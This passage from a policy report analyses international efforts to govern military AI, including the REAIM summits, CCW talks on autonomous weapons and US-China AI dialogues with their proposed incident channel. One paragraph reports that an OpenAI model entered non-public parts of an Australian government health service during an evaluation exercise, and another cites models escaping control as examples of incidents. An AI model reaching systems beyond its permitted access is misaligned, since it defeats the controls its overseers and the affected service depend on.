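China's refusal in Seoul is harder to explain, because Beijing has said little about its reasons. The Seoul text was more specific than the one from The Hague, and China may dislike taking on more detailed commitments in a forum run by American allies. It prefers to discuss rules for weapons at the UN, and it can make a promise about nuclear weapons directly to an American president, who can make the same promise in return. This explanation is likelier than an objection to the Seoul text's passage on human control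 of nuclear weapons, which Washington had removed from its own declaration. Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden two months after Seoul, and in 2026 China also stayed out of the A Coruña text, which had no such passage.

### Why neither rival signed in A Coruña

Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit on 4 and 5 February 2026 endorsed its 20 principles on the day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35. The principles cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. Governments would also share information about how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security".

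RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, counts 40 endorsements three weeks later. The summit's text was the first from REAIM that neither China nor the United States supported. RSIS attributes the lack of support to the summit's delay from 2025, worsening relations between the two powers, and quarrels between Washington and Europe, including one over the possible American annexation of Greenland. Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about transatlantic ties had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, added that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

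The change of US administration also matters. The Biden administration supported the 2023 and 2024 texts, whereas the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration later that month, but it was vague and did not cover their armed forces.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. The dilemma applies more to a binding limit on weapons than to the A Coruña text. An army that tests its software and trains its officers loses little against a rival that does neither, and may well fight better. The dilemma is more serious if human approval slows an attack, or if reporting on oversight shows an adversary how a system works.

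The hosts could have asked for much more. An independent commission that the Dutch government set up after the first summit made five main recommendations in September 2025. According to RSIS, the A Coruña text includes two of them: to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. The drafters left out the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and would almost certainly have refused to sign if the text had included the nuclear agreement.

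The summits have led to more than signed declarations. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, Kenya hosted consultations for African governments in 2024 and 2025, and two UN bodies launched voluntary guidelines at A Coruña for companies that supply military AI, developed with Microsoft and others. But nobody had announced a fourth summit when the third closed. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said REAIM had reached an "inflection point" now that the UN was taking up the subject.

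### Votes at the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea had themselves brought the subject to the UN by sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution called for a three-day exchange among governments in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS therefore sees the UN discussions as a way to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries, and doubts that competition from the UN explains the poor result in A Coruña.

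UN General Assembly resolutions on weapons are not legally binding, and states give up little by voting for them. The votes are most useful as a record of where governments stand.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. China and the United States had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but evidently did not want other UN members to supervise how they kept that promise.

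On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 156 votes in favour. It urged governments in Geneva to finish working out the elements of an agreement before a major conference the following year. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. China had also abstained on that resolution.

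### What China calls an unacceptable weapon

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Campaigners welcomed its support for a ban. A Chinese working paper that month proposed defining such weapons by five traits.

China still uses that definition. In its July 2022 working paper, China (2022) called it the key to negotiating any practical control. It argued for focusing on weapons that carry a lethal payload, because the technology also has civilian uses and a broader discussion would raise more objections and might produce nothing. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

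The Lieber Institute explains that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has five traits at once. It must be lethal, operate with no possibility of human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to evolve by itself in ways that humans do not control. This definition leaves out many weapons.

| Weapon | Trait that is missing | Unacceptable under China's definition? |
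|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself for hours, but that an operator can recall | Nobody can stop it | No |
| A swarm that keeps attacking soldiers after losing its radio link, using software that never changes | Uncontrolled evolution | No |
| A drone that catches other drones in nets | Lethality | No |
| A weapon that nobody can influence or recall, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself new behaviour | None | Yes |

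Armies are trying to build weapons close to the tank-hunting drone and the swarm. No sensible commander would want the weapon in the last row. The laws of war already prohibit it, as they do all indiscriminate weapons, so China's proposed ban would add almost nothing to existing law.

China would still require "appropriate" human involvement for the weapons it calls acceptable. Mako reads this as closer to having a person watch the system and step in if needed than to having a person approve each attack. He argues that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible if such a weapon killed civilians. As a party to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of its new weapons, but it reveals very little about how it does so. Mako adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

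A reasonable defence of the narrow definition is that states building autonomous systems might accept a ban on a small class of weapons, which negotiators could widen later. The CCW has worked like this before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them on a large scale, and China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined. But blinding lasers were weapons that an army might have deployed, and the ban covered them without requiring four other traits as well.

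China says it supports a binding agreement. In December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI and said that countries, "especially great powers", should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum and backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Governments would first have to agree on what to regulate and how far the rules should reach. As long as other states reject the Chinese definition, Beijing can say that conditions are not mature, and so favour a treaty in principle without having to accept one soon.

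### The road to the Review Conference

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible agreement by consensus, leaving open whether the agreement would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks.

By September 2025, Brazil had said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to campaigners for a treaty. The supporters included several American allies. France, Germany and Italy were among the 44 states behind a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted in November 2025, but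 Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea were not.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of the chair's presentation, though the session ran into the early hours of Saturday. Three days of preparatory talks for the November conference began soon afterwards, and governments drew very different conclusions from the report. The UN transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria calling for a mandate to negotiate. France wanted a new mandate to discuss a future instrument, and Japan wanted more talks aimed at rules that could gain consensus. The United States praised the report and called the CCW the best and most credible forum. Russia was willing to keep discussing "separate questions" and insisted that existing law was adequate.

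China's delegate said that China favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a commonly acceptable plan of work based on the experts' report. The statement was more positive about new rules than Russia's. But a plan of work is less than a mandate to negotiate, and "commonly acceptable" meant that Russia and the United States would have to agree to it.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

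Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating a legally binding protocol and finish it by 2028. About a dozen states supported a shorter deadline of one year.

On 4 November, the United States proposed a rival plan for the experts to work for five more years on a non-binding text (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that governments can adopt voluntary rules faster and update them as technology changes, and that such rules would apply to every country instead of only those that ratified a treaty. It also argued in its paper that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that more accurate attacks by these weapons could spare civilians.

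Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were written for human decisions. The Red Cross points out that a soldier who fires a rifle knows roughly where the bullet will go, while an autonomous weapon may strike a target its user did not foresee. The American point about accuracy could still be right for some weapons, but it is a better argument against a total ban than against rules on how armies test and supervise such weapons. Washington's preference for voluntary rules is also awkward because it had declined to endorse a voluntary text in A Coruña nine months earlier.

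On 12 and 13 November two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had refused its consent unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia also wanted the whole observer session to stop if any member state complained about an observer. These conditions were aimed at the European Union, which attends as an observer and often uses its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States and Britain objected.

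The same quarrel held up the Review Conference when it opened on 16 November (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Once delegates got to the substance, the proposal for a protocol had majority support, which would have been enough if the conference decided by vote. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

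The proposal's supporters spent the last two days making concessions, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose author favours a treaty.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
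| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The alternative verb that appeared on Thursday came from the experts' 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have meant continuing the same work. The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the CCW is already a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. By 2:00 on Saturday morning the supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had not authorised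 him to accept any negotiations. The supporters then dropped both terms.

Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons. States will not decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until they have finished drafting it, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Any state can then block a binding protocol.

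### What the mandate is worth

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, also quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who thought governments had merely put off the problem for two more years. António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026.

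The change of verb may matter less than the delegates thought. In 2019, largely at Russia's urging, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in December 2024. The new Geneva mandate also goes a little further than the old one, because the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But unlike the Geneva experts, the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty and could take decisions by a two-thirds vote.

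China got roughly what it had asked for in September from the conference: a plan of work, based on the experts' report, that Russia and the United States could accept. Løvold attributes the objections on the final night to Russia and, to a lesser extent, the United States, and mentions none from China. But because two other powers were blocking a protocol, China did not have to reveal whether it would have blocked one too, and its support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature" went untested.

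The division among American allies also helped China. Belgium and New Zealand were proposing a treaty that the United States opposed, France and Germany had endorsed negotiations, and Japan was stressing consensus. As a result, nobody could ask Beijing to respond to a common Western position. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the Thursday of the conference and, according to Bessent, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That evening, delegates in Geneva were still arguing about whether to negotiate rules on much the same subject.

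### Speed against participation

Voluntary declarations are much quicker than the Geneva talks. Governments endorsed the first REAIM text at the end of a two-day summit, while negotiators in Geneva took twelve years to reach a mandate for drafting an instrument. Declarations also do not need majority support, so the hosts in A Coruña could publish a text that more than half of the states present would not endorse.

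The drawback of that freedom is that a government can ignore a declaration it dislikes. The 40 states behind the A Coruña text may test their own systems more carefully, but without China and the United States they cannot reduce the danger that Chinese and American systems will misread each other in the Taiwan Strait. Voluntary declarations can still win both powers' support, as the 2023 text did. The two stopped endorsing the declarations as the texts became more specific and politics changed in Washington.

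The consensus rule has kept China, Russia and the United States in the talks. Their armies are among those that a treaty would most need to restrain, and Japan and the United States both value the CCW for bringing these countries together. The rule also lets them stay without giving up much. Russia held up a conference on autonomous weapons over the European Union's speaking rights and faced few consequences beyond some criticism. The talks have so far produced agreement on principles and elements, but no limit on any weapon.

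Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to look outside the CCW. States frustrated by slow progress in Geneva have done this before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred countries joined each ban, and the first made mines much harder to sell. China, Russia and the United States joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began withdrawing from the mine ban because they feared Russia, which was free to use mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could lose members for the same reason, especially as armies come to rely on these weapons for more tasks than they ever used mines for.

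A smaller agreement might still be possible in Geneva. The American declaration of 2023 calls for armies to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and one of the five traits China considers unacceptable in a weapon is that it cannot be stopped. If the experts kept only that trait, the rule would be that weapons must remain stoppable, which both governments have separately come close to endorsing. Washington would probably want the rule to be voluntary, and inspectors could not easily check compliance. The experts would also face a practical question that the broader texts do not address, which is what a weapon should do if an enemy jams the stop signal.

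## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders can announce an understanding on the day they meet because, unlike the parties to the weapons convention in Geneva, they don't need anyone else's consent. But each government publishes its own account of the meeting, and the accounts often differ.

### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American team at the first official talks on AI. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

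The Americans wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI. They told reporters beforehand that their restrictions on technology were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation raised them. The White House afterwards called the discussion "candid and constructive", and said the United States had expressed concern about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had objected to the American restrictions and supported the UN as the main forum for AI governance. Neither government announced a result or a date for another meeting.

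A second round still seemed likely that August, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing and the Chinese foreign ministry said one would take place at an appropriate time. The second round never took place. Biden had already withdrawn from the presidential election, so Beijing had little reason to put effort into a forum that his successor might abandon. The Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

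The choice of delegates may also have limited what the talks could achieve. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, complains that foreign ministry bureaucrats led the Chinese delegation instead of technical experts. The same complaint applies to the American delegation, which was led by a White House official and a State Department envoy.

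### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. American and Chinese experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in unofficial talks beforehand.

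The sentence about nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. If an AI system misreads satellite data as a missile attack, and a president with a few minutes to respond believes it and orders a launch, nobody has broken the promise, because a human made the decision. The same is true if software picks the targets and the president approves them.

The United States had already adopted a broader rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and for carrying it out. It therefore gave up nothing in Lima. Outsiders cannot tell whether China did, because China reveals little about how it commands its nuclear forces.

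The leaders did not define "human control" or arrange for anyone to check it. Their statement was not a treaty, so a later president could drop it without notice. But in mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### Beijing, May 2026, and the Mythos model

The Trump administration took office in 2025 opposed to restricting American AI laboratories, which it wanted to keep ahead of China's. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. It gave a small group of organisations access for defensive work and later added 150 more. According to ChinaFile, members of the administration then began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and in June Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing.

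ChinaFile's editors write that Mythos "seems to have spooked officials" into opening talks with China as well. Trump flew to Beijing about a month after the Mythos announcement, which fits that account but is circumstantial evidence.

Mythos also worried China. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it, and Chinese security companies admitted that they had no comparable tools for responding to an AI-driven attack. That gave Beijing a reason to talk, but it also gave Chinese companies a reason to build such tools themselves. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, described the field as a contest to be first to use agents and computing power.

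During the Beijing summit, according to ChinaFile, Bessent announced that the "two AI superpowers" would begin talks and agree on a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue when asked at a press briefing. According to Xinhua, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to develop AI and improve its governance. Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

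Specialists disagreed about what the visit achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the leaders with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

### Washington, September 2026

*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two governments were preparing their first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return. They ended up discussing AI and tariffs on the same day. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for economic and trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end.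 Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. American companies were unusually worried about their own products. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced a precautionary slowdown that month, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also scaled back development. Trump had played down the need for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". In his opening remarks, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

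The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they included a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to the name "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but does not use that name.

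The Chinese foreign ministry also said in its one-page summary that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News. Apart from the name, the two governments' accounts of the AI agreements match, which is good evidence that both meant to set up the dialogue and the channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in a CNBC interview the day after the leaders met. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported.

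Xinhua's account does not confirm this. It presents the call to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control as Xi's own view, not as something the leaders agreed, and does not connect it with military operations. Xi had said much the same in Washington eight weeks earlier, so the statement is not evidence of a new promise. Xinhua does report an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

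The English reports leave unclear whether Xi meant security or safety risks, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Xinhua's longer report uses "security risks", while the shorter version on the Chinese government's website uses "safety risks".

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. Or Xi may have agreed in private, and Chinese officials avoided publishing anything that would bind the army. But in Lima the two governments published matching sentences on nuclear weapons, so Beijing is sometimes willing to confirm a promise of this kind. Until it does the same for the Shenzhen understanding, that understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

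Bessent's wording covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement but is weaker, because it requires only human involvement, not human control. A general could comply by approving a campaign and then letting software choose its targets for days. The wording also does not clearly cover an unplanned clash between two patrolling drones, which could start a war, because nobody would have launched an operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

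| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussion of AI risks; concern about misuse by China | Objections to American restrictions; support for the UN |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
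| Washington, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue" and an incident channel | "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in launching any major military operation | Xi's call for human control of AI |

### The November round and the Miami summit

The two governments had promised that their new dialogue would meet in November. Chinese officials told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides had run out of time for details in September and so left the specific questions to the November round (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

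On 8 October a Bloomberg journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month.

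The round does not appear to have taken place as a separate meeting by early December. Officials may have held it quietly, or the two governments may count their discussions around the Shenzhen summit as the round. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. In either case, the public would not know whether the two governments had settled how the incident channel works.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The published plans concern trade, and officials have not named AI as an agenda item. According to AsiaOne, the leaders still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide the future of their tariff truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved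 after the Shenzhen meeting.

### What an alert would involve

The AI channel is for incidents, so an official who notices something unusual needs to know whether it counts as one. Some American commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which needed no definition of an emergency because leaders could use it to send any message.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements leave most of these questions open.

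| Question | What the governments have published |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one; no threshold or examples |
| Who sends and answers alerts? | The two governments; no named offices |
| How fast must an alert go out? | Swiftly; no deadline |
| What must it contain? | Nothing published |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing published |
| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing published |

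Some secrecy is sensible, since criminals could flood a published phone number with false alarms. But the governments could describe the threshold without revealing the phone number, and until they do, companies will not know what to report to them.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two sides must first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. Its examples are models that escape or go out of control. Bessent has instead emphasised misuse by non-state actors, which can happen when a model is doing exactly what its user wants.

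A recent accident shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule based on loss of control would probably have required an alert, while a rule based on serious harm might not have. Neither rule would clearly apply to the actual case, because Australia is not part of the channel.

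The choice of office is just as important. The US Treasury leads the dialogue, but a hospital or power company under attack would normally call the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency. On the Chinese side, the duty officer would need the authority to wake a regulator or an AI company's chief engineer. Beijing has left American crisis calls unanswered before, and this could happen again if the first person contacted must seek permission to reply.

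### A Chinese model and an American hospital

Suppose criminals download the weights of a capable Chinese model and run it on rented servers in a third country. The model finds a flaw in an Ohio hospital's software and writes the code to exploit it. The criminals lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom. Ambulances have to take patients elsewhere, and one patient dies on the way.

The hospital's staff would know within minutes that they were under attack, but investigators might not learn that a Chinese model was involved until days later, from a seized server, if they learned it at all. So the channel could do little for the first victim and, at best, might help prevent the next attack.

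It is also unclear which government should send the alert. Bessent described a line on which each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving "its" models. The model in this example is Chinese, so Beijing would be responsible, but it would probably not know about an attack in Ohio. Washington would know, but the model is not American. It would be better for whichever government first learns of an incident to report it, wherever the model comes from.

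The attack might not meet the threshold in any case. It is misuse by a non-state actor, which Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent, but it would not count under a definition based on loss of control, because the model followed instructions. One patient's death might also be too small an incident for a channel between great powers. If thousands of hospitals had the same flaw, however, waiting for more deaths would defeat the purpose of a warning. A threshold would have to depend on how far an attack could spread as well as the damage so far.

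If Washington did send an alert, Beijing could not switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot close their accounts or check records of what they asked for, as a company that sells access to its model can. The developer could still explain which safeguards the criminals had removed and test its next model for the same weakness. Chinese police could look for suspects in China, though the two countries already have arrangements for such requests. Most usefully, the Chinese authorities could check whether their own hospitals had the same flaw and fix it.

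The alert could also prevent a misunderstanding. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other or how to respond, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack. An American official who saw Chinese software in a hospital's network, for example, might suspect the Chinese state. If Washington described the evidence and Beijing quickly denied involvement, the president would have something to consider besides retaliation, although a guilty government would also deny it. If Beijing promised to help, that promise would be easy to test.

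Beijing would have reason to be wary of the call. Bessent has said publicly that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and Chinese officials might expect a report about the hospital to become part of a campaign against models that compete with American ones. They would cooperate more readily if both governments agreed beforehand that an alert was not an accusation and that neither would publish it without the other's consent. Washington would find the second condition difficult because the hospital, its patients and Congress would want to know what had happened.

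### Sceptics and supporters

According to ChinaFile, American critics say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military and arms control talks, and that it will use a dialogue on AI mainly to complain about export controls. The history of dissembling matters little for a warning line, which gives China little to exploit. The concern about export controls has some support, since Chinese officials did raise them in Geneva. Some Chinese commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times.

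Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing globally, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her objection applies more to limits on AI than to exchanging warnings. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported.

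Supporters mostly defend the talks as a modest start. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy could. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hold back even that. A contributor to ChinaFile suggests starting with biological weapons, since both countries could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. One practical advantage is that companies could do this without either government inspecting the other's models.

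Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might be slow to cooperate and that California could try out arrangements with China first. Most of the leading American AI laboratories are in California, but the state cannot represent the federal government on national security, which is most of what the official talks are meant to address.

Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. If anyone can download a model, its developer can prevent misuse like the attack on the hospital only before release. China already requires developers of public AI services to register with its internet regulator, whereas the American testing arrangements are voluntary. The United States would therefore have to change more than China to adopt a common rule requiring developers to test.

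## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

After Geneva, the American and Chinese governments held no second round of AI talks for 28 months. In that time, a group of experts from both countries met at least four times to discuss AI and national security, including the danger that AI could help start a nuclear war. They could meet partly because unofficial, or Track 2, talks don't commit anyone to anything.

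R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in these dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what the dialogues produce. Experts can test wording on their counterparts, and if the counterparts object, neither government has proposed anything. Experts also have more time. Edelman notes that serving officials can rarely spend 100 hours on one dialogue.

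### The Pugwash model

Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Zhou Peiyuan, came from China. The conferences that followed gave American and Soviet scientists regular contact, and many attendees also advised their governments.

Scholars often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about two treaties. In 1962 Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which Moscow considered spying. At a Pugwash meeting in London that September, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed seismic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. Khrushchev offered to accept three of them in a letter to Kennedy in December. But the governments still disagreed about inspections, and their 1963 treaty left out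 underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

The case that unofficial dialogues influenced policy is stronger for missile defence. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash that building missile defences would push a rival to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, rejected this argument when the US defence secretary made it in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to two defended sites. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists who had heard the argument abroad helped to persuade their own government. But missile defence was also expensive and worked poorly, and American officials were making the same argument, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists contributed.

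### Inside the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on AI at its annual forum. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then asked the centre's chair, Fu Ying, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round was held that October. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that there had been 14 rounds by February 2026. The teams meet in third countries, recently Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and met by video during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private bodies, have funded the work.

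Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought these memos were among the most useful parts of it. If Americans believe that Chinese officers do not understand these failures, they may expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and feel pressure to do the same. A well-informed memo from the Chinese side weakens that argument for rushing.

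The teams also work through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of them, never revealed which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own side. The first scenarios already included AI and nuclear weapons. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon from escalating. The delegations took turns choosing the scenarios, and each learned from the other's choices what the other feared most.

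Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody in these games wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans involved. This is encouraging but weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, where the players would answer to superiors and might not know that the other side's attack was an accident.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams found early on that they were using the same words differently. By February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans 42, and they had worked out joint interpretations of 25, according to an interim report by Tsinghua CISS. In August 2024 they published two parallel glossaries, in which each team gives its own definitions. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, has called the result a shared glossary, China Daily reported. The two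 glossaries fall short of agreement, but readers can compare them to see where the two sides differ.

The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), is stricter about human control than the leaders have been. It has three requirements for "meaningful human control" of a weapon:

- The operator makes an informed, conscious decision.
- The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful.
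- Designers have tested the weapon and the operator has proper training.

A president who ordered a nuclear launch because of a false AI warning would keep the Lima promise but arguably fail the second requirement.

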